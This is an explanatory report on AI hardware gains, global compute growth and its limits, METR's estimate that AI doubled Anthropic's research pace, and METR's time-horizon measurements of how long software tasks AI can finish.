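Estimates of how much better Rubin is than GB300 range from 2-fold to 30-fold. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports the highest, which come from Nvidia's own tests. Other results come from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, to which makers submit their results for review. Nvidia (2026) published its results for agents in November, and ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* covers the training results.

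*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's own index, which uses a chip's specifications, including memory and links, to estimate how many agent requests it can serve. The Russian technology site iXBT gives some of the index's results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

| Chips | Measure | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
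| Rubin over GB300 | Training speed per chip | Up to 2× | MLPerf |
| Rubin over GB300 | Agent capacity per chip | 2.2× | Epoch AI's index |
| Rubin over GB300 | Agent output per kilowatt | About 11× | MLPerf, provisional |
| Rubin over GB300 | Agent output per megawatt | Up to 30× | Nvidia's own tests |
| GB300 over H200 | Agent capacity per chip | 8× | Epoch AI's index |
| GB300 over H200 | Agents per megawatt | Up to 20× | Artificial Analysis benchmark, reported by Nvidia |

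The 11-fold result depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Both systems ran Kimi K3, a newer model in the Kimi series, and had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once with 32 chips and about 101 kilowatts. The GB300 system handled 48 requests with 48 chips and 60 kilowatts. That comes to 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Rubin and 37 for GB300. (Per chip the gain is even larger, about 28-fold, because the Rubin system used more power per chip.)

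GB300 was serving only one request per chip at a time, compared with 32 for Rubin, so it got almost none of the benefit of batching. A customer who accepted slower answers would probably see a much smaller difference between the two chips. MLCommons had also not yet verified the Rubin results.

The comparison with H200 is a little more independent. Artificial Analysis designed the benchmark used around recordings of agents fixing problems in public code, and it keeps the test set private so that makers can't tune their systems to it. But Nvidia chose which result to publicise, and "up to 20×" describes one model at one required speed.

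The 2-fold gain in training speed is the most relevant figure for forecasting what AI can do, because training uses much more of a chip's arithmetic capacity than generating text does. The larger gains affect how fast and cheaply agents can run, but only for operators who need high speeds.

Performance per dollar has improved even more slowly. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. At 2025 prices, a GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Epoch AI's measure counts an 8-bit operation as twice a 4-bit one, so it leaves out any savings from switching to shorter numbers.

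Google's TPU v6e gives almost 6 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Amazon's Trainium2 gives more than 4 times. Epoch AI prices these chips at what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin, so a company renting a TPU from Google wouldn't get the whole saving. Nvidia's claim that Rubin produces tokens at up to 35 times lower cost comes from the same tests as its 30-fold claim, so it deserves the same caution.

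### How fast total capacity is growing

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch AI, the world had roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales of the H100 took off. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google's supply was still rising quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped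 computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter.

In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported much faster growth. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. You's 2.5-fold is the growth in what companies sell each quarter, and Li's 2.6-fold is the growth in everything sold to date. If sales grow at a steady rate, the accumulated total eventually grows at the same rate, so the two should be close. The 4.6-fold figure covers the same accumulated chips but uses Epoch AI's index, which rates newer chips higher for their memory, links and 4-bit arithmetic. The average unit of arithmetic could therefore do about 1.8 times as much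 agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). The main reason is Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 had half of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity for agents.

The 4.6-fold estimate has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about sales but not about the index. The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, and it ignores how good the software is. In a check with Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved only about half the output the index predicted. The growth rate is still correct if every chip falls short by the same proportion, but 4.6 is too high if older chips with more mature software come closer to their predicted output.

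Growth at this rate probably won't last. According to iXBT, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next chip is also a smaller improvement. On Epoch AI's index, Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as GB300, whereas GB300 scores 8 times as high as H200. Growth of about 3-fold a year seems a better assumption for 2027. In May, Epoch AI got a similar figure, 3.4-fold, by extrapolating growth in arithmetic and bandwidth.

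Even 4.6-fold growth may be too slow to satisfy demand. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year. Token counts are a rough proxy for computing demand because they don't show model size, and small models use much less computing per token. But if demand keeps growing that fast, companies will have to ration their best models, raise prices or move users to smaller models. Agents that work on software would be affected early because they have long histories to process.

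### From a new chip to a new model

A new chip takes a long time to affect what AI can do. Nvidia first sold GB200 chips, part of its Blackwell generation, in the fourth quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, Blackwell accounted for about 60% of the world's spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's sales data, but it took another year to make up half of the accumulated computing power. If Rubin, the next generation, follows the same path from the end of 2026, it will account for most new spending by mid-2027 and half of the accumulated computing power around mid-2028.

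Buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI counts chips when a company sells them, which may be months before they are running.

Then the developer has to train, test and release a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It released the model in March 2023, almost three years after Nvidia launched the A100. Other developers have moved faster. xAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running at its Colossus 1 site by September 2024 and released Grok 3, which it trained there, five months later.

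If a large system takes a few months to assemble and a model takes another five to nine to train and release, the first major models trained mainly on Rubin would come out between mid-2027 and early 2028. On the same assumptions, models trained on Rubin Ultra would come out in mid-2028 at the earliest. Companies can run existing models on new chips much sooner, so agents may get faster and cheaper well before they get more capable.

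Forecasts for different years therefore depend on different hardware:

- **To early 2027.** Dario Amodei's six-to-twelve-month forecast of January 2026 needs nothing beyond chips that were already running in 2026.
- **2027.** Amodei's forecast of end-to-end coding within one or two years, made in February 2026, falls due between early 2027 and early 2028. Most of the models that could fulfil it will come from Blackwell chips and their rivals at Google and Amazon, though some of these chips were still awaiting installation in December 2026.
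- **2028.** The AI Futures Project's earlier median, mid-2028, relies on large Rubin systems, which hardly anyone had installed by December 2026.
- **After 2028.** The project's other median of mid-2030 and METR's estimate of about 2032 depend on Feynman and on later chips that don't exist yet.

### Chips, memory and packaging

Several things could delay this hardware, and the tightest constraint keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 it was high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit.

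By spring 2026, there were shortages throughout the supply chain for AI computing. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* quotes Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis as saying there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. Renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost about 30% more than in the previous November. Anthropic began limiting access to its models at busy times, and GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its coding assistant. Makers of chips, networking gear and cooling equipment had invested too little to keep up with demand.

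In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said he expects the memory shortage to get much worse. A memory shortage limits both how many chips Nvidia can finish and how many agents each chip can serve. Patel also predicted that by 2030 the main constraint will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

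### Power and local opposition

AI data centres worldwide drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. That is about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The AI chips used 11.8 gigawatts of this, and cooling, networking and other equipment used the rest. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, power demand would reach about 190 gigawatts by the end of 2028, more than six times New York State's peak use. This is a rough estimate, and better cooling or faster improvement in chips would lower it.

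Patel doesn't think power will be a problem in the United States, and a shortage of chips to fill new buildings suggests that he was right, at least in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would be hard if developers couldn't find electricity.

Political opposition may be the harder problem. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban large new data centres until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar ones.

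### Money

Better chips alone would not sustain the current growth. If performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year and the computing power sold rises 2.5-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would still rise by about half each year, but the industry's total capacity would grow much more slowly than it does now.

The largest buyers are nearing the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had already borrowed more than $100 billion between them in the first four months of the year.

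Some of that money pays for capacity that will only arrive later. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would make about $600 billion of capital spending in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in the interview that this would be enough to rent close to 50 gigawatts of computing for a year, far more than the companies could switch on in 2026. A sudden fall in investment would therefore affect new capacity more in 2028 than in 2027.

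AI developers' own spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and its growth at fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $640 billion a year, more than SemiAnalysis expected those four companies to invest in 2026. Anthropic could only pay for that if its revenue grew almost as fast.

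A single developer can grow its computing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI's total computing grew fivefold a year, as fast as the training compute of frontier models, while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, and it would need every AI chip in the world by about the end of 2028. It could delay this by using a larger part of its own chips for training, but it needs many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You, quoted in Transformer, considers it unrealistic to release a model with 100 times more training compute every two years, which would take a tenfold increase in capacity each year. Doing it every three years might be feasible, but would still take almost a fivefold increase each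 year.

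## Whether AI-assisted research is speeding progress up

If developers can't keep enlarging their training runs at the recent pace, more of the improvement will have to come from better methods, which AI might help researchers find faster. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers use Claude to write code and test ideas. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data.

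### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, says they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of past efficiency gains, training compute figures, headcounts, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. AP reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

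The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier index scores and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. For example, if the index rose by 14 points a year before the break and 27 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

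The real ratio was also 1.9, with the break in October 2025 and a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, part of the evidence comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without all the newest models, was 1.7. Luisa Rodriguez, who covered the study for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and that almost every version gave a ratio of around 2.

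METR's overall estimate is also about 2, but this is a judgment based on everything its staff saw. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team members disagreed among themselves.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic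 were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had promised stricter security and monitoring once its AI sped research up enough to make two years of progress in one. That gave it a reason to report a small speed-up, although it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to report a large one. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for the share sale that it has reached that threshold.

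### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, each year brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace, and AI supplies 0.8 of that extra year. In that case, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to without AI.

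Progress sped up at around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is some evidence that AI-assisted research is contributing. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. Anthropic also reports that Claude went from doing almost none of the company's research from end to end early in 2026 to doing about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

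However, AI explains some parts of the period better than others. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model clearly above the company's old trend, it interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains to human research. Its models at the time had given little help, according to the company's account in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. METR's 80% can be right only if AI's contribution grew from minor to dominant within months. That is possible, given how quickly the models improved, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

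Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's previous research had also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

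### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor

Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on progress. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's author thought a gain this large was very unlikely at the time.

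Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the productivity gain from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In one standard economic model, if coding makes up half the job and the rest goes no faster, multiplying coding output by 8 multiplies total output by only 8^(1/2), or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. When code is easier to produce, people also try ideas they would once have rejected, and much of that extra code may not prove useful.

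Even if AI speeds up staff work, researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a team takes ten days to test an idea, with four days of staff work and six days of running experiments on the company's chips. If AI makes the staff twice as fast, the test takes 2 + 6 = 8 days, so the team is only 1.25 times as fast. If AI did the staff work instantly, the test would still take six days. If the chips are already busy, the team can't make up the time by starting more experiments at once.

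AI would help this team more by reducing the computing its experiments need. If a better design gave the same answer with half the computing, the test would take 2 + 3 = 5 days, and the team would be twice as fast. Adding more agents would help less. A hundred agents can propose a hundred ideas at once, but they have to share the same chips, and some can't choose their next experiment until they see the result of the last one.

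Research also supplies only part of the progress. Suppose a company has been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, 9 from larger training runs and 6 from better methods. If its research becomes twice as productive, better methods add 12 points instead of 6, and the total yearly gain rises to 21 points, 1.4 times the old pace. To double the pace to 30 points a year, better methods alone would have to add 21 points, 3.5 times as much as before.

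How much more staff effort this takes depends on how far effort can replace experiments. If the two matter equally, then

research output = (staff effort × compute for experiments)^(1/2)

Getting 3.5 times the output from the same compute would take 3.5^2, or about 12 times, the staff effort. This matches the Slack polls, but that means little because the estimate depends heavily on its inputs. For example, if better methods had supplied 9 of the original 15 points, about 7 times the effort would be enough. More chips for experiments would lower both figures.

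These inputs are only illustrative, but a doubling caused mostly by AI seems to require a very large gain in staff productivity. Either AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, or something else explains more of the doubling than METR thinks.

### Progress still depends on computing

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic's progress may still depend on using more compute. In the example above, larger training runs account for 9 of the 30 points gained each year. If the runs stopped growing, the company would gain at most 21 points a year, and probably fewer, because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

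The published conclusion also covers only training compute. Anthropic needs chips for experiments and for the agents that help run them, so a company could rely less on ever-larger training runs and still need more chips for research.

Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year. If that growth corresponds to 9 points, then the 21 points from better methods correspond to about a 43-fold gain in efficiency in a year, up from about threefold before the acceleration. This is near the top of the 2- to 50-fold range that Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers likely for algorithmic progress. The doubling is therefore surprising, though not impossible, which is a good reason to look for other explanations.

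### Other explanations for the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he thinks the same scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had similarly argued, before METR's study, that later models might return to a slower pace if Mythos used more compute than the trend would predict.

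Ord's reading can be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a steady trend over several years can include one large step. METR saw the compute figures, which outsiders have to guess, and the three newer models have kept the index rising quickly since Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which are just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but readers can't use the unpublished evidence to choose between 1.4 and 2.

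Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's public scale. He found that it broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the whole industry, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's. Mowshowitz still thinks Mythos should be compared with earlier Claude models. He argues that if the tests had always undervalued Claude, they would undervalue Mythos too, so its better score reflects a real change. METR accepts that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. But catching up should matter less once a company reaches the front, and Anthropic's newest internal models are better than any the public has seen. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's conclusion with public data, expecting to cast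 doubt on it, but ended up agreeing with it.

A change in training methods could have a similar effect. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists several possible explanations for METR's result, including a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If it gives better returns than pretraining, a company can make faster progress without using more compute in total. The gain would be temporary, since a company can move only so much of its compute.

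According to Epoch AI, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The industry's progress nearly doubled in speed when AI could do far less research than it can now, so a second doubling doesn't have to come from AI either. However, METR did have access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning when it made its estimate.

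Money is another possible cause. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company with that much new income can buy more data, staff and experiments even if its training runs grow no faster than before. METR had expected that any clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in such inputs. Hanson raises the possibility that the doubling reflects diminishing returns to cash or hardware. If Anthropic's resources grew much faster than before and its progress only doubled, each extra dollar may be buying less improvement.

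OpenAI credits automation with only a minor part of its pretraining gains in 2026, so these causes could have played a larger part. Its assessment may reflect a real difference between the companies, or just how hard it is to separate research from the tools researchers use.

For software work, the most important doubt is that the index covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass, but not tasks such as deciding which feature customers need. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that OpenAI's records of real tasks show much slower gains than forecasts based on benchmarks. The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics haven't risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous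 problems.

AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research considerably. The exact figures of 2-fold and 80% are much less certain, because both depend on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Whether the acceleration can continue

If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, each milestone would arrive sooner, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner. Fitting two straight lines to the scores can't show whether this is happening, because the later scores might lie on a curve that keeps getting steeper. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration across the industry, it compares straight lines and lines that change slope with several curves, including an exponential one. METR saw signs that some growth rates at Anthropic had risen further in recent months.

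Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats AI-assisted research as a set of feedback loops. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and a 10% rise in research output improves AI by 8%. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the loop's strength is 0.4. An initial 10% improvement in AI then leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the strength were 1 or more, the later improvements wouldn't shrink, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

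Wu finds, by a rough calculation, that the real loops are still too weak for this but seem to be getting stronger. She also warns that AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale above. Both estimates predate METR's study, which suggests that AI contributes more than many had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, was among those who then moved their forecasts earlier. But METR measured how much faster progress has become, not how much each new improvement adds to the next, so its result doesn't show that the loop has reached a strength of 1.

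METR has little confidence in its finding that no major obstacle is likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. The finding covers compute for both experiments and training. Outsiders can't examine the reasons for the finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. METR also can't rule out a much faster acceleration within six months.

The 12 months end in autumn 2027, before the limits on money and chip supply are likely to tighten. METR's view therefore lends some support to forecasts that software work will change quickly during 2027, but it is little help with forecasts for 2028 or 2030. By then, a company with much faster researchers may lack the chips to test their ideas.

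## How the length of software tasks AI can finish has grown

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in hours of human work. This gives a better idea of how large a job a model could take over from an engineer than a capability index, which only shows that one model is better than another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Its chart, which became one of the best known in AI, showed that the length of the tasks the best models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

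### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to grade it.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

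Next, METR connects the model to tools and runs it about six times on each task, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

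80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on 1-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of passing are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line against the logarithm of human time, so the odds are even at 4 hours, which is halfway between 1 and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale. This agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, an 80% horizon of 1 hour and a β of 1. Another agent with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

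A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. The agent is usually several times faster on the ones it completes. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

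A thousand 1-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

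### The trend up to May 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The new version had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. It re-tested the more important models and later added new models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
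| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five figures date from January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its results for recent models by up to 20%.

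The estimated growth rate is higher when the trend starts later. In METR's January analysis, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days measured from 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days from 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days from 2024 (about 17-fold).

Mythos was an early test of the faster rates. Its 16 hours is about 1.6 doublings above the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken 11 months, but the two models came out about five months apart. Because their uncertainty intervals overlap, this is only moderate evidence, though it fits the recent trend much better than the long-term one.

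By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To find an agent's limit, it needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. The interval for that model is so wide that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical accident, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

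### Harder tasks and weaker judgment

METR responded by publishing a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. They estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This rate is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Running out of tasks in the spring had therefore hidden further progress.

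The update also included open-ended work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers marked the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

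Models are still getting better at this kind of work. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But two ratings on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

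Like the gains on Anthropic's index, the tenfold yearly growth therefore applies only to work with a clear end point. Results on companies' own work are much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### From two days of work to a month

Forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will manage much longer projects. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach it from 16 hours. That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 if it doubles every 7 months. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos result, AI would have an even chance of finishing a month-long task in about May 2027 or May 2028.

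The answer also depends on the starting point. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is a better starting point for anyone who needs more than a 50% chance of success.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at the 3.6-month pace | Months at the 7-month pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end of the Mythos interval) | 4.3 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 55 hours (high end of the Mythos interval) | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
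| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 19 | 38 |

AI would therefore be able to finish month-long tasks with 80% success sometime between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, stresses that even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks, and notes that METR publishes no figures for 95% or 99% success. METR's response to this kind of criticism is that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR therefore has a good reason not to publish the figure, but it may be the one employers care about most.

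The 80% horizon, which requires more reliable success, would trail the 50% horizon even if both grew at the same rate. If it is a quarter as long and both double every 3.6 months, it will reach any given task length about seven months after the 50% horizon does.

### How much a few tasks can change the result

METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. For example, when it switched to a new collection of tasks in January, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

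About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them. When METR left these out, most recent models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

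Running the same tasks more times wouldn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian re-analyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) and found that an agent got the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore give much less information about an agent than one attempt at each of six different tasks.

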